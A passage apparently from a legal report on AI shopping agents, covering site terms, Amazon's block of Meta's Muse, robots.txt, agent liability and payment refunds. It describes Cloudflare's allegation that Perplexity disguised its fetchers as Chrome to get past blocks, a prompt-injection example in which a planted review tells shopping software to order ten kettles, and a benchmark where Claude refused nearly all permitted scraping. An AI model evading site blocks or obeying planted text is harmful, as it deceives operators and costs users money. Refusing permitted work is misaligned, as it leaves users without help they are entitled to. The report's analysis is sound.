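In California, X's lack of ownership was a reason not to enforce its terms, but in Europe a lack of legal protection for data can leave a website freer to restrict its use by contract. PR Aviation ran a Dutch website that compared budget airline fares using flight data from Ryanair's site, where visitors had to tick a box accepting terms that prohibited automated extraction for commercial purposes. The EU's database directive gives lawful users of protected databases some freedoms that a contract cannot take away.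 In Ryanair v. PR Aviation (2015), the EU Court of Justice held that these freedoms do not apply to a database that has neither copyright nor the directive's special database right. Ryanair could therefore restrict the use of such data by contract, subject to national law. Ordinary shoppers in Europe have some protection that PR Aviation lacked, because courts can disregard unfair standard terms in consumer contracts.

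### Amazon blocks Muse

In September 2026, Amazon used its agent clause against Meta, which had just launched Muse, an AI assistant that could shop for its users. Amazon asked Meta to exclude the Amazon store, and Meta declined. Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of September 20, as reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026).

People who had sent Muse to the store began seeing a pop-up. According to Constantin, it said that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated Amazon's terms, "to which our customers have agreed". The notice identified the customers as the contracting party and did not mention hacking.

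Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. It also objected that Muse could open account pages and purchase histories at users' request. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf* (Deutscher, 2026) cites GeekWire's report that Amazon considered this "an undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts". Amazon also complained that AI agents bypass the personalized parts of its pages. It compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

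Meta did not answer reporters' questions about the block, but when it launched Muse, it said that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because a separate secure store holds them. This only partly answers Amazon, because Meta's systems still hold the passwords even if the AI model never sees them. Deutscher reports that Meta could in theory access the data in a user's copy of Muse. Meta was testing a version that would prevent this and planned to release it later in the year. Neither the secure store nor the new version addresses the complaint that Muse does not identify itself.

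Amazon also had advertising income to protect, which TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) puts at $68 billion for the previous year. The same article reports that Amazon was working to block agents from Google and OpenAI too. Amazon's block does not seem to have hurt Muse much. Meta's shares rose more than 11% the next day, and by October Muse accounted for most of the AI agent traffic that HUMAN Security measured.

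Muse is a remote agent because it runs on Meta's cloud servers. Amazon could have argued under Power Ventures that Meta itself was entering the store without permission, and the August ruling would have given Meta little protection. Amazon instead relied on the contract and a technical block. It also relied on contract law in its amended complaint against Perplexity, filed the day after the Muse block began.

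### Suing a provider that never agreed

If the provider is not a party to the terms, a site operator can turn to tort law. The closest fit is interference with contract, which applies when an outsider gets someone else to break an agreement. In California, the operator must prove that it had a valid contract with a third party, that the defendant knew about it and acted intentionally to induce a breach or disruption, and that a breach or disruption followed and caused damage.

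Perplexity knew about Amazon's terms, and an unlabeled visit breaches them. Whether Perplexity induced the breach is more debatable. Alsup accepted an inducement claim at an early stage of the X case because Bright Data marketed tools specifically for scraping X. Comet's Assistant works on many sites, and the user decides where to send it. But a provider that omits the label after a site has asked for it, or releases an update to get past the site's block, is doing more than selling a general tool.

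Damage is the hardest element to prove when an AI agent buys a single kettle, because the shop still gets its $40. Amazon might claim lost advertising income, but its customers have not promised to look at ads. It would have to argue that it would have blocked the agent if the agent had been properly labeled, and that the customer would then have visited the site themselves and seen the ads. That is possible, but the customer might have bought the kettle elsewhere.

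Trespass to chattels requires harm to the servers. The leading California case, Intel v. Hamidi (2003), concerned a former employee who sent unwanted emails to Intel's staff. The state's supreme court held that an interference short of taking the property is trespass only if it impairs the property or deprives the owner of its use for a substantial time. Neither the harm to Intel's reputation nor the staff time spent trying to stop the emails met that test.

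X's first complaint failed this test, but in November 2024 Alsup allowed a more detailed one. In his second order in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), he found X's account of how scrapers strained its servers plausible. X said that scrapers made up only 3% to 5% of its traffic but up to 99% of requests to some parts of the site. It said that they forced it to buy 10% to 20% more server capacity, at a cost of over $100 million a year, and that some servers still failed.

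An AI agent that opens twenty pages to buy a kettle does nothing like this, and it may put no more load on the shop's servers than a human customer would. A site operator would have a better case if it could combine the visits of everyone who uses one provider's agent, as X's complaint did for scrapers in general. It would still have to show that the total strained its servers, which is unlikely while AI agents are a fraction of a percent of visitors.

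Trademark law is poorly suited to banning agents. A site operator has to show that the provider used its name or logo in a way likely to confuse people about who is behind a product or has endorsed it. A provider may truthfully tell a user that the kettle comes from Amazon. Amazon could have a claim if the provider advertised its AI agent as though Amazon were a partner, but that claim would concern the advertising, not the agent's use of the site.

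California's unfair competition law covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. An "unlawful" practice has to violate some other law, so a claim based on the CFAA fails if the CFAA claim does. A site could instead argue that an AI agent commits fraud by passing for a person. In his first order, Alsup found nothing inherently deceptive about using different IP addresses, because internet users have no general duty to identify themselves by a particular address. He contrasted this with a company that is expelled from a site for harmful activity and returns under another account to do the same thing. An agent that simply doesn't disclose that it is an AI is closer to the user with different IP addresses. Answering "Are you a robot?" falsely would be a clearer misrepresentation, though the site would also have to show that the falsehood caused it a loss.

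### Block, suspend or sue

A site operator can enforce a ban on AI agents by blocking them, without winning any of these claims in court. Alsup wrote that X was generally free to use technical barriers, citing a rule that owners may use reasonable force to protect their property even against harmless interference. This supports Amazon's block on Muse. Blocking works only if the operator can recognize the agent, though, which is much easier with a remote agent than with a local one.

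The site can also suspend the customer. Amazon's terms let it refuse service, close accounts or cancel orders at its sole discretion, so it would not have to prove damage. But losing an account, perhaps along with years of digital purchases, is a severe penalty for using a prohibited agent to place an ordinary order. Amazon suspended some Comet users and then reversed that decision. Blocking the agent while leaving the account open, as Amazon did with Muse, achieves most of the same purpose and harms the customer far less.

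Suing the customer makes little sense. The breach may be easy to prove, but the damages would be close to zero, and Amazon's terms would send the case to a court in King County, Washington. An order telling one customer to stop would not affect the others.

The provider is the most practical defendant because it alone can add a label for every user with one update, but it also has the weakest tie to the contract. In *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) advise retailers to ban automated agents explicitly, make consent conspicuous, and keep records of letters, blocks and attempts to get around them. In an interference claim, those records would help prove the provider's knowledge and intent, but would be less useful for proving damage.

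### Terms that nobody reads

There is a good case for leaving these disputes to contract law. Breach of contract is not a crime, so nobody risks prison over how an agent identifies itself. Sites must also show damage, which filters out complaints about harmless visits, and shops that welcome AI agents can write different terms.

The usual objection is that customers don't read terms and that Amazon can change its own at any time. The Ninth Circuit gave similar reasons in Nosal's case for not letting such terms define a crime. Those reasons carry less weight, but still some, when the likely consequence is a blocked purchase. In his comments on McCarthy's post, Goldman warns that contractual barriers could become so tangled that people incur legal liability just by failing to research whether they may visit a site. But he also asks why the law shouldn't back up Amazon's wishes, which it had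 made clear, though he expects site operators to claim more control than they need.

The agent clause makes the problem worse in one respect, because even someone who reads it and learns that their software must identify itself probably won't learn whether it does. It seems fair for a site to refuse the software under such a clause, but much less fair to treat the customer as a wrongdoer, at least until it has told them plainly that this AI agent is not allowed.

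Amazon's pop-up appeared at the moment it mattered, so it gave far better notice than a paragraph near the end of a long document would. It works less well for the tasks that people delegate most completely. If a remote agent buys a kettle while its user sleeps, the pop-up opens in a browser in a data center, and the agent may be the only one to read it.

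## Does robots.txt apply to an agent sent by a user?

Site operators have had a way to give instructions to visiting software since 1994, when Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt. A crawler is supposed to fetch this file first and follow its rules. People weren't sending software to shop for them at the time, and they now disagree about whether the rules apply to an agent acting for a user.

### Five lines from a shop

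A shop's file might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
User-agent: *
Disallow: /checkout/
Allow: /checkout/delivery
```

The first two lines put the whole site off limits to GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training data. The other three apply to every program the file doesn't name and put the checkout off limits, except for a page about delivery.

*RFC 9309*, the technical standard for robots.txt files by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, sets out how a program should read them. The program looks for its own name in the user-agent lines, ignoring capitalization, and follows the rules underneath. If its name isn't there, it follows the rules under the asterisk. If there is no asterisk either, no rules apply. When two rules fit the same page, the program follows the longer one, which is why the delivery page stays open.

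OpenAI also runs ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for ChatGPT's users. Because its name is not GPTBot, only the shop's checkout rule would apply to it. A local agent that sends the same user-agent string as Chrome has no distinct name for the shop to list, so at most it would fall under the asterisk.

Nothing on the server forces a program to obey robots.txt. Koster and colleagues write that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules and that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". They advise anyone who wants to control access to use a security measure such as a password. They also warn that listing a path in the file reveals it to everyone.

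### Is it a browser's visit or a bot's?

The robots.txt standard defines crawlers broadly, as "automated clients", and an AI agent is automated. But the standard's example is a search engine following links from page to page, and the problem it describes is the inconvenience of crawlers visiting an entire site. It mentions browsers separately, as programs that display a page. It has no category for a program that opens a page because someone has just asked it to.

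Google classifies fetchers by who starts the visit, so one that makes a single request for a user is not a crawler. If a user could have opened a page in a browser, it seems odd that they may not ask software to open it. For example, if Google's read-aloud tool had to obey robots.txt, someone who needs pages read to them could lose access to pages that everyone else can see.

Rules written for search engines can also stop an agent from finishing a user's task. A shop may disallow its checkout pages in robots.txt simply because they are useless in search results. An AI agent that obeyed the rule could find a kettle for the user but not buy it. Some shops would welcome that and others would lose a sale, but the file would look the same in both cases.

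The argument for applying robots.txt to anything automated starts from the burden on the site. The server does the same work whoever asked for the page, and the person who asked may never see the site. Chowdhury describes an unwritten bargain in which websites let search engines copy their pages in return for visitors. By mid-2026, according to Cloudflare, Google's crawlers fetched about five pages for every visitor Google referred, compared with nearly 190 for Perplexity and the high hundreds for OpenAI. These ratios include crawls for training data, which bring no visitors, and Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a remedy.

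Chowdhury also cites a Pew Research Center study that recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to search pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to those without one. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference, but a publisher would fear that they did.

That fear is reasonable for a publisher that depends on advertising, but much less so for a shop, which still gets its $40. The number of pages seems to matter too. Pattison and colleagues, who want users to be able to delegate their access, argue that rules made for scrapers fit AI agents badly because scrapers mostly did things no human user could do alone. But they accept that an agent asked to choose a restaurant may scrape reviews from many pages, or have another program do it. Opening one page that the user named is close to what a browser does,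 while reading 400 reviews in a minute is close to crawling, even if a user asked for it. A site operator can't express this difference in robots.txt, which only lets them set rules by crawler name and URL path.

### What the providers promise

The large AI companies agree that their crawlers should follow robots.txt, but they disagree about programs that a user sets in motion.

| Program | When it visits | Documented policy on robots.txt |
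|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | To collect training data | Follows it |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | When a user asks ChatGPT something | Rules "may not apply" |
| Google's common crawlers | On automatic crawls, as for search | Always follow it |
| Google-Agent | When a user gives it a task | Generally ignores it |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | To collect training data | Follows it |
| Claude-User (Anthropic) | When a user asks Claude something | Follows it |
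| Perplexity-User | When a user asks Perplexity something | Generally ignores it |

OpenAI gives the same reason as Google, that a user initiated the visit. Search Engine Journal reports that Perplexity does too. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI's earlier documentation applied robots.txt to ChatGPT-User as well.

Anthropic is the exception. It tells site operators that disallowing Claude-User in robots.txt will stop Claude from retrieving their pages to answer a user's question, and it promises that its bots will not try to get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep programs out. This probably puts it at a disadvantage, since an assistant that respects robots.txt will sometimes fail where a rival succeeds. But the promise covers crawlers and fetchers, and Anthropic treats the browsers it hosts for Claude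 to carry out tasks as a separate category, Claude-Agent. Claude may therefore follow different rules when a user asks it to read a kettle review than when a user asks it to buy the kettle.

These policies all concern named programs, so a shop can't use them to predict what an unlabeled local agent will do.

### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare publicly accused Perplexity of disguising its software to get around robots.txt and firewall rules. Some Cloudflare customers had used both to keep out Perplexity's programs, then found that Perplexity could still access their content.

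In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues report that they bought new domains that no search engine had indexed and no public link led to. They disallowed all bots in each site's robots.txt file and used firewall rules to block the two programs that Perplexity declares, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. When they then asked Perplexity about the sites, it answered with details of their content.

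Corral and colleagues reported that when sites blocked Perplexity's declared programs, more requests arrived with the user-agent string of Chrome on a Mac. These requests came from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range and switched between networks. The team estimated 3 to 6 million such requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million a day under Perplexity's own name.

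Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User fetched robots.txt, found that the site disallowed it, and stopped. When Cloudflare replaced the rule with a block page, ChatGPT-User stopped again. No other program visited in its place. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking Perplexity's disguised traffic.

CyberScoop reported that a Perplexity spokesperson called Cloudflare's accusation a "sales pitch" and said that the bot in it "isn't even ours". Cloudflare has a commercial interest here because it sells bot management, as iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion* points out. In a longer reply, Perplexity suggested that Cloudflare had confused it with BrowserBase, a company that provides cloud browsers for AI agents. PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity* quotes Perplexity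 as saying that it uses BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day.

Perplexity also argued that it wasn't crawling. According to Montti's *Perplexity Says Cloudflare Is Blocking Legitimate AI Assistants*, the company said it fetches pages only to answer a particular question, and doesn't index them in advance or train models on them. It compared itself to Google's user-triggered fetchers. Montti found the comparison imperfect because Google's fetchers did things like reading text aloud, but the comparison is closer now that Google lists a full AI agent among them.

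Perplexity may be right about the traffic totals, which depend on Cloudflare's ability to recognize software that doesn't identify itself. But an error in those totals would not explain how Perplexity knew what was on a new website that had blocked both of its declared programs. If a request was sent through BrowserBase to answer a Perplexity user's question, it would still have been made for Perplexity.

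In Cloudflare's test, a person did ask about each site, so Perplexity can reasonably say that its software was fetching pages for a user and that robots.txt, a file for crawlers, didn't apply. But Cloudflare also accuses Perplexity of presenting the software as Chrome to get into sites that had blocked it by name, and a user's request is a poor excuse for that.

### The legal weight of a request

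In the United States, the clearest ruling on robots.txt comes from a copyright case. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, IGN and Mashable, sued OpenAI, alleging in part that GPTBot had copied its articles despite instructions in robots.txt not to. For this claim, it relied on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Under the statute, such a measure requires visitors to apply some information or process to get in, as a password does.

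In *Opinion & Order*, Stein (2025), a federal judge in New York, dismissed Ziff Davis's claim that ignoring robots.txt is circumvention. Stein held that robots.txt controls access no more effectively than a "keep off the grass" sign, since a crawler can reach the page just by "impertinently disregarding the request". Stein also held that disregarding a request is not circumvention, which requires disabling the measure, for example by decrypting a file. Ziff Davis had cited Healthcare Advocates, a 2007 case in which a robots.txt file did stop people from viewing an archived site through the Wayback Machine. Stein replied that the facts of that case were unusual and that the court had warned against generalizing from them.

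Before this ruling, Ziff Davis had also asked to add allegations about industry practice and about how OpenAI understood robots.txt. Stein refused in a second *Opinion & Order* (2025). Robots.txt was made for programs like GPTBot, so an agent fetching pages for a user should be at least as safe under section 1201.

Elsewhere the law is unsettled. In *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, Goldman reports that a search of US case law found only 17 decisions that mention the file. He expects scrapers to cite Stein's ruling as a reason to treat robots.txt as legally irrelevant, including under the CFAA, where the ruling casts some doubt on whether the file could be a "gate". For public pages in the Ninth Circuit, the reasoning in hiQ already supports that doubt.

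Robots.txt carries more weight as evidence of what a site operator wanted and what a visitor knew. In eBay v. Bidder's Edge (2000), a California federal court ordered an auction aggregator to stop crawling eBay, on a theory of trespass to chattels. Robots.txt was only one sign of eBay's objection, since the company had also complained directly and blocked the crawler's addresses. In Field v. Google (2006), the court held that an author had licensed Google to store copies of his pages because he knew how to tell it not to and chose not to. In Associated Press v. Meltwater (2013), however, the court refused to infer a publisher's consent just because it had no robots.txt rule. If a provider's fetcher reads a rule that names it and opens the page anyway, the provider would struggle to deny knowing that the site objected.

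Robots.txt on its own is a weak contract. Contracts need agreement, and a user who sends an AI agent to a shop has almost certainly never looked at the file. The standard that defines robots.txt also describes it as a request, which makes it hard to present as binding terms. A shop can get around this by requiring visitors, in its terms of service, to follow robots.txt, but then it is enforcing the terms, with all the difficulties that involves.

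European copyright law gives machine-readable instructions a clearer legal role. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use. For content on the open web, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example of how to reserve it, and robots.txt is an obvious candidate. Copying that would otherwise be permitted can be infringement if it ignores a valid reservation. Research organizations have a separate exception that publishers cannot opt out of.

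The directive defines mining as automated analysis of text and data to generate information, such as patterns and trends. That might cover an AI agent that compares 400 kettle reviews, but placing an order doesn't fit the definition well. According to the recitals, nobody needs permission to mine mere facts, which would include the price of a kettle.

### Do AI agents obey?

In *SCRAPEBENCH*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) tested whether AI models follow these rules on their own. They collected the terms of service and robots.txt files of 1,895 popular websites. At 1,626 of them, at least one of the two documents explicitly prohibited scraping, and at the other 269 neither did. An AI model labeled the sites, and a manual check of a 15% sample agreed with its labels about 98% of the time. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then received a page-fetching tool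 and an instruction to scrape each site's landing page. Fetching any ordinary page from a site that prohibited scraping counted as a violation.

Given only the plain instruction, five of the six models almost never complied, while Grok complied at 11% of the sites. Giving the models links to robots.txt and the terms helped little. GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms at 83% of the sites, but complied at only 14%. When the researchers pasted the full text into the prompt, GPT, Claude and Gemini each had a compliance rate above 70%. When told to ignore the rules, most of the models again complied very rarely. Claude refused almost every request under that instruction, including 98.5% of those for sites that had no ban.

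The models' stated reasons make the low scores look less like defiance. In about 70% of the violations where a model gave a reason, it had read robots.txt, found no ban there and disregarded the terms. At 1,024 of the 1,626 sites, the ban was only in the terms. A model that treated robots.txt as the site's full policy would have obeyed the file at all of those sites and still counted as a violator. An audit of 14,000 domains by Longpre and colleagues, which Chowdhury cites, also found that the two documents often contradict each other. Site operators could fix some of these contradictions themselves.

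Imperial and colleagues also gave 180 people a similar task, asking them to decide whether to press a button to scrape each of 15 sites. With no mention of the rules, people declined to scrape 49% of the sites that banned it, far more than the models did. But they also declined at 39% of the sites without a ban, so much of this was general caution. A strong legal warning raised the two figures to 65% and 46%. Claude distinguished between the two kinds of site much better than people did, but only when the documents containing the rules were pasted into its prompt. It then declined at 84% of the sites with a ban and 8% of those without.

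The benchmark counts fetching one landing page at a user's request as a violation, although Google and OpenAI think robots.txt need not govern such fetches. The instruction to "scrape" also makes the task sound more like data collection than a request to buy a kettle would. The researchers tested models with a bare fetching tool, whereas a provider can have ordinary code check robots.txt before the model receives anything. Such a check is probably why ChatGPT-User stopped so reliably in Cloudflare's test.

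Measurements of live traffic avoid some of these problems. In one reported by Search Engine Journal, ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and a program called Youbot each opened disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them in robots.txt. The finding for ChatGPT-User differs markedly from Cloudflare's, but OpenAI hasn't broken a promise, because it now warns that the rules may not apply. Some of the visits may have come from impostors, since anyone can copy a program's name.

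Most site operators haven't disallowed these newer programs in robots.txt. In the same measurement, 9% of European websites disallowed Claude-User and 13% disallowed Perplexity-User, while in North America the figure was 26% for each. A site that disallows both will probably keep out only Claude-User, because its provider has promised to obey robots.txt.

### What might replace it

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published RFC 9309, has a working group on AI preferences. According to Chowdhury, the group is drafting a standard vocabulary for how automated systems may use content, along with a way to attach those preferences to robots.txt or to the server's replies. A site could then object to a use, such as AI training, without listing every company's crawler. The main categories Chowdhury lists are AI training and search, and neither describes an agent doing a task for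 a user. The group's charter also excludes enforcement.

Anthropic began recognizing a "no AI training" signal based on this work on October 30, 2026. If a site's robots.txt names ClaudeBot, that rule takes priority over the general signal. The change does not affect a user who wants Claude to read a page for them. Cloudflare's own extension lets a site choose among three levels of use, "immediate", "reference" and "full", but it too expresses only a preference.

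Chowdhury's terms.txt proposal comes closer to accounting for whether an agent is acting for a user, since it treats agents that fetch for a specific person as a separate class. A site's operator can allow, refuse or charge for visits to each part of the site, depending on their purpose. In Chowdhury's example, a publisher refuses AI training on its premium articles but admits an agent for one cent a request if the agent carries a delegation token, a signed record of what its user has allowed.

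The file uses one word, "agent", for both software that serves a person and software that serves an answer engine, so a site has to rely mostly on the token to tell a user's agent from the rest. Like robots.txt, the file does not enforce its own rules. Chowdhury pairs it with software on the site's server that checks each request, and a prototype added less than a millisecond of delay. That software can verify who made a declaration but not whether it is true, so an agent could claim to be running an errand for a user while collecting prices for its provider. The site would have to notice the pattern later and withdraw permission.

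The proposal also deals mainly with reading. The purposes it lists are search, AI training, archiving, research and "agent", and its sample permissions cover reading articles. A shop could adapt it by setting different terms for its checkout pages. If the shop charged the sample price of a cent per request, an AI agent that opened twenty pages would add 20 cents to the cost of a $40 kettle.

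## Who is bound and who pays when the agent acts?

A site operator that lets an AI agent in may receive an order the user never wanted. Who must pay for the goods depends on contract, payment and tort law, most of which predates AI agents. According to Chargeflow (2026), a company that helps merchants contest payment disputes, no law written for purchases by AI agents was in force in the United States, the EU or the United Kingdom in November 2026.

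### Contracts made by software

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a buyer whose warehouse computer reorders stock at night can't escape the order by arguing that no person saw it. A buyer might once have tried that argument, because a contract requires agreement and a computer doesn't agree to anything in the ordinary sense. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (1999) drafted UETA as a model statute for the states, and every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

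Under section 14 of UETA, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Section 9 attributes an electronic order to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comments count the acts of a person's software as the person's own. The commissioners reasoned that software is a tool with no will of its own, so whoever uses it is responsible for the results. The Restatement of Agency likewise treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. But the commissioners foresaw that software might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if it did.

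E-SIGN, the federal electronic signatures act of 2000, has a similar rule. Under the U.S. Code's *General rule of validity* (2010), a contract isn't invalid just because software helped to make it, provided the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The provision has no test for attribution, so a court has to look elsewhere, usually to state law.

Under UETA, the person who uses the software is bound, but the comments assume that this person also controls how it works. They attribute the intention behind a machine's contract to the "programing and use of the machine", but with an AI agent, the provider programs it and a consumer uses it. Proskauer points out that a developer could program its tool to buy from a preferred partner even when the user would get better value elsewhere. For an ordinary kettle order, a court would still almost certainly bind the user,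 who asked for a kettle and whose account the agent used.

In July 2024, the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing what their software does. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting terms that companies could use in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, but someone buying a kettle has no chance to negotiate. Without an agreement, article 7 attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was unexpected.

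In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) lists factors that help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited. Control might suggest that this person is the provider, but the guide recognizes that people often use systems that are run by third parties and that users can barely control. The guide does not affect any claim users have against those third parties.

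Article 8, which is optional, limits this rule. It bars the shop from relying on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the shop knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The user therefore bears the risk of an unexpected action when the shop had no reason to know that the user did not expect it.

Treating software as a tool binds the user to its orders more tightly than treating it as a hired shopper would. A human legal agent has actual authority only for what they reasonably believe the principal wants. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant told to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant probably has authority to pick a $150 courier over a $75 one, because the boss left the method open. But an assistant who is asked for one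 kettle and buys ten lacks authority for that order. The shop could then hold the principal to it only through apparent authority, which depends on what the principal led the shop to believe. A tool has no authority to exceed, so its user can't argue that it went beyond its authority. This may matter little in practice, because a working login and a saved card are about as much reassurance as an online shop ever gets.

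### One kettle ordered, ten delivered

Suppose a user wants one $40 kettle, but their AI agent buys ten for $400. The agent used the user's account and placed the order after going through a page that showed the quantity. The obvious remedy is to return nine. Many shops would accept them, and consumers in the EU can generally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. The rest of this example assumes that the shop refuses, as an airline might refuse to refund a nonrefundable ticket.

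The user's own wording may have caused the problem, as with "order the $40 steel kettle for the ten of us in the office". If the agent orders ten kettles, the user owes the shop $400, because the shop received an ordinary order and had no reason to doubt it. The user also has little to claim from the provider, because a reasonable human assistant might also have bought a kettle for each person, though a careful one might have asked first.

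If the user wrote "one kettle" and the model typed 10 into the quantity box, the user is probably still bound. The comments to UETA describe a similar case, in which a buyer orders 100 widgets but the buyer's own system changes the order to 1,000. Unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for catching such changes, the general law of mistake applies. It usually lets someone cancel for their own mistake only if the other side caused it or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. A shop might not suspect a mistake in an order for ten kettles, which could be for a guesthouse, but it should suspect one in an order for 4,000 to a one-bedroom apartment. Article 8 of the UNCITRAL law would lead to much the same result.

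This user has a better claim against the provider, for up to $360 less whatever the spare kettles are worth. If the provider is the user's legal agent, which is easier to argue for a remote agent, it had a duty to act with ordinary competence and stay within the user's instruction. If it only supplied software, the user has to rely on the provider's terms and tort law. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's client alert, treats this dispute as unresolved. The outcome would depend on what the user said, how the AI agent interpreted it and what records exist.

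The shop's page may also have caused the error. It might advertise a kettle at $40 but say only in pale gray print that it is sold by the case. If the page would mislead a reasonable person, the user can usually cancel and recover the $400 from the shop without having to blame the provider. Recovering the money is harder if a person would have noticed the words but the software missed them, for instance because they were part of a photograph. A page that is clear to people does not become deceptive just because a model misreads it. But a shop that has seen AI agents make the same mistake fifty times has reason to know that another such order may also be a mistake.

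In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling, although the airline's policy did not allow it. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found negligent misrepresentation and awarded him C$650.88 in damages. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The case supports customers misled by a company's software, but it did not concern software acting for the customer, so it does not show who pays when a user's AI agent gets an order wrong.

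The last possible cause is prompt injection, in which someone plants text that an AI agent treats as an instruction. For example, a review under the kettle might include an instruction for shopping software to set the quantity to ten. If the seller wrote the review, that is fraud, and the user can cancel the order. If a stranger wrote it, both the user and the shop are innocent. The user could compare the order to a forgery, since UETA's comments allow evidence of fraud or forgery to defeat attribution. The shop would reply that nobody broke into the account and that the user's own tool followed the planted instruction.

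Once the shop has shipped the kettles, it probably has the better argument, because a contract brought about by a stranger's deception generally stands if the other side acted in good faith and relied on it. The shop's position is much weaker if it knew about the planted text and left it up. The user can recover the loss from the attacker, if anyone can find them, or perhaps from a provider that failed to guard against a well-known attack.

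### A typing error the statute forgives

Under section 10 of UETA, an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's software can undo the result if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must promptly report the error, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. A shop cannot remove this right in its terms. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Change or error during transmission of electronic record* is one state's version of the rule.

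A person who types 10 instead of 1 on a shop's website can therefore cancel if the shop has no confirmation page. They cannot use the rule if their AI agent types 10. The commissioners limited the rule to human error and left errors by software to an agreed security procedure or the law of mistake. The rule also does not seem to cover a user who mistypes the instruction to the agent, because the user made that error with the provider's software and the comments refer to the software of the other party to the sale.

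The rule suited commerce in 1999, when a business usually owned the software and an individual dealt with it. The commissioners wanted to give the business a reason to add a confirmation page. Uganda's *Electronic Transactions Act* (2011) has a similar imbalance. It binds a party that uses software to make a contract whether or not that party reviewed the terms, but it binds a party dealing with someone else's software only if that party could have reviewed them.

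With an AI agent, the consumer is the one using the software, so these statutes put a person buying a kettle in the position intended for a business. Putting the loss on the shop would not obviously be fairer, since the shop had even less control over the agent. The agent's provider is best able to prevent the error, but section 10 of UETA covers only the buyer and seller. In practice, the consumer loses less protection than this suggests, because most shops have a confirmation page and a human who clicks past it loses the protection too.

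### What the bank will refund

A user who cannot cancel the order may try to reverse the payment. US law limits how much consumers can lose when a thief uses their card. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, sets out the limits for debit cards. A customer who reports a stolen card within two business days of learning about the theft can lose at most $50. The limit rises to $500 for a later report. There is no limit for transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first theft, if an earlier report would have stopped them. The bank cannot raise these limits because the customer was careless, even if they wrote the PIN on the card. For credit cards, the usual limit is $50, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025).

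These limits apply only to unauthorized transactions. Bits about Money's *One Regulation E, Two Very Different Regimes* quotes the federal definition for debit cards and other electronic transfers, which requires that the transfer come from "a person other than the consumer without actual authority" and that the consumer receive no benefit from it. The payment for ten kettles does not count as unauthorized under this definition, however a court describes the AI agent. If the agent is the user's tool, the user started the transfer. If the provider started it, the user had given the provider the means to pay, and Goodwin explains that the law then presumes authorization even when the agent exceeds what the user intended.

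A customer who writes the PIN on a card and loses it to a thief is therefore better protected than one who gives the card details to a reputable AI agent that malfunctions. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) acknowledges that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes and that these could be costly. Banks benefit from that reading, but some of their lawyers are less sure of it. Lande (2026) warns in *New Reg E Liability* that AI tools could dramatically increase what banks owe under the same rules. According to Chargeflow, regulators have not yet applied the authority test to AI agents.

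A user who paid by credit card can also dispute the charge under the Truth in Lending Act if they did not accept the goods or the shop did not deliver them as agreed. A user who refuses nine of the kettles at the door could try this whether the cause was loose wording or a model error, though the shop can answer that it delivered what the order listed. The user's case is strongest when the shop's page was misleading. Goodwin expects some consumers to use this right for purchases they merely regret. In practice, the merchant bears the loss rather than the bank, and a merchant that loses too many disputes risks penalties. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would add a similar right for debit transfers.

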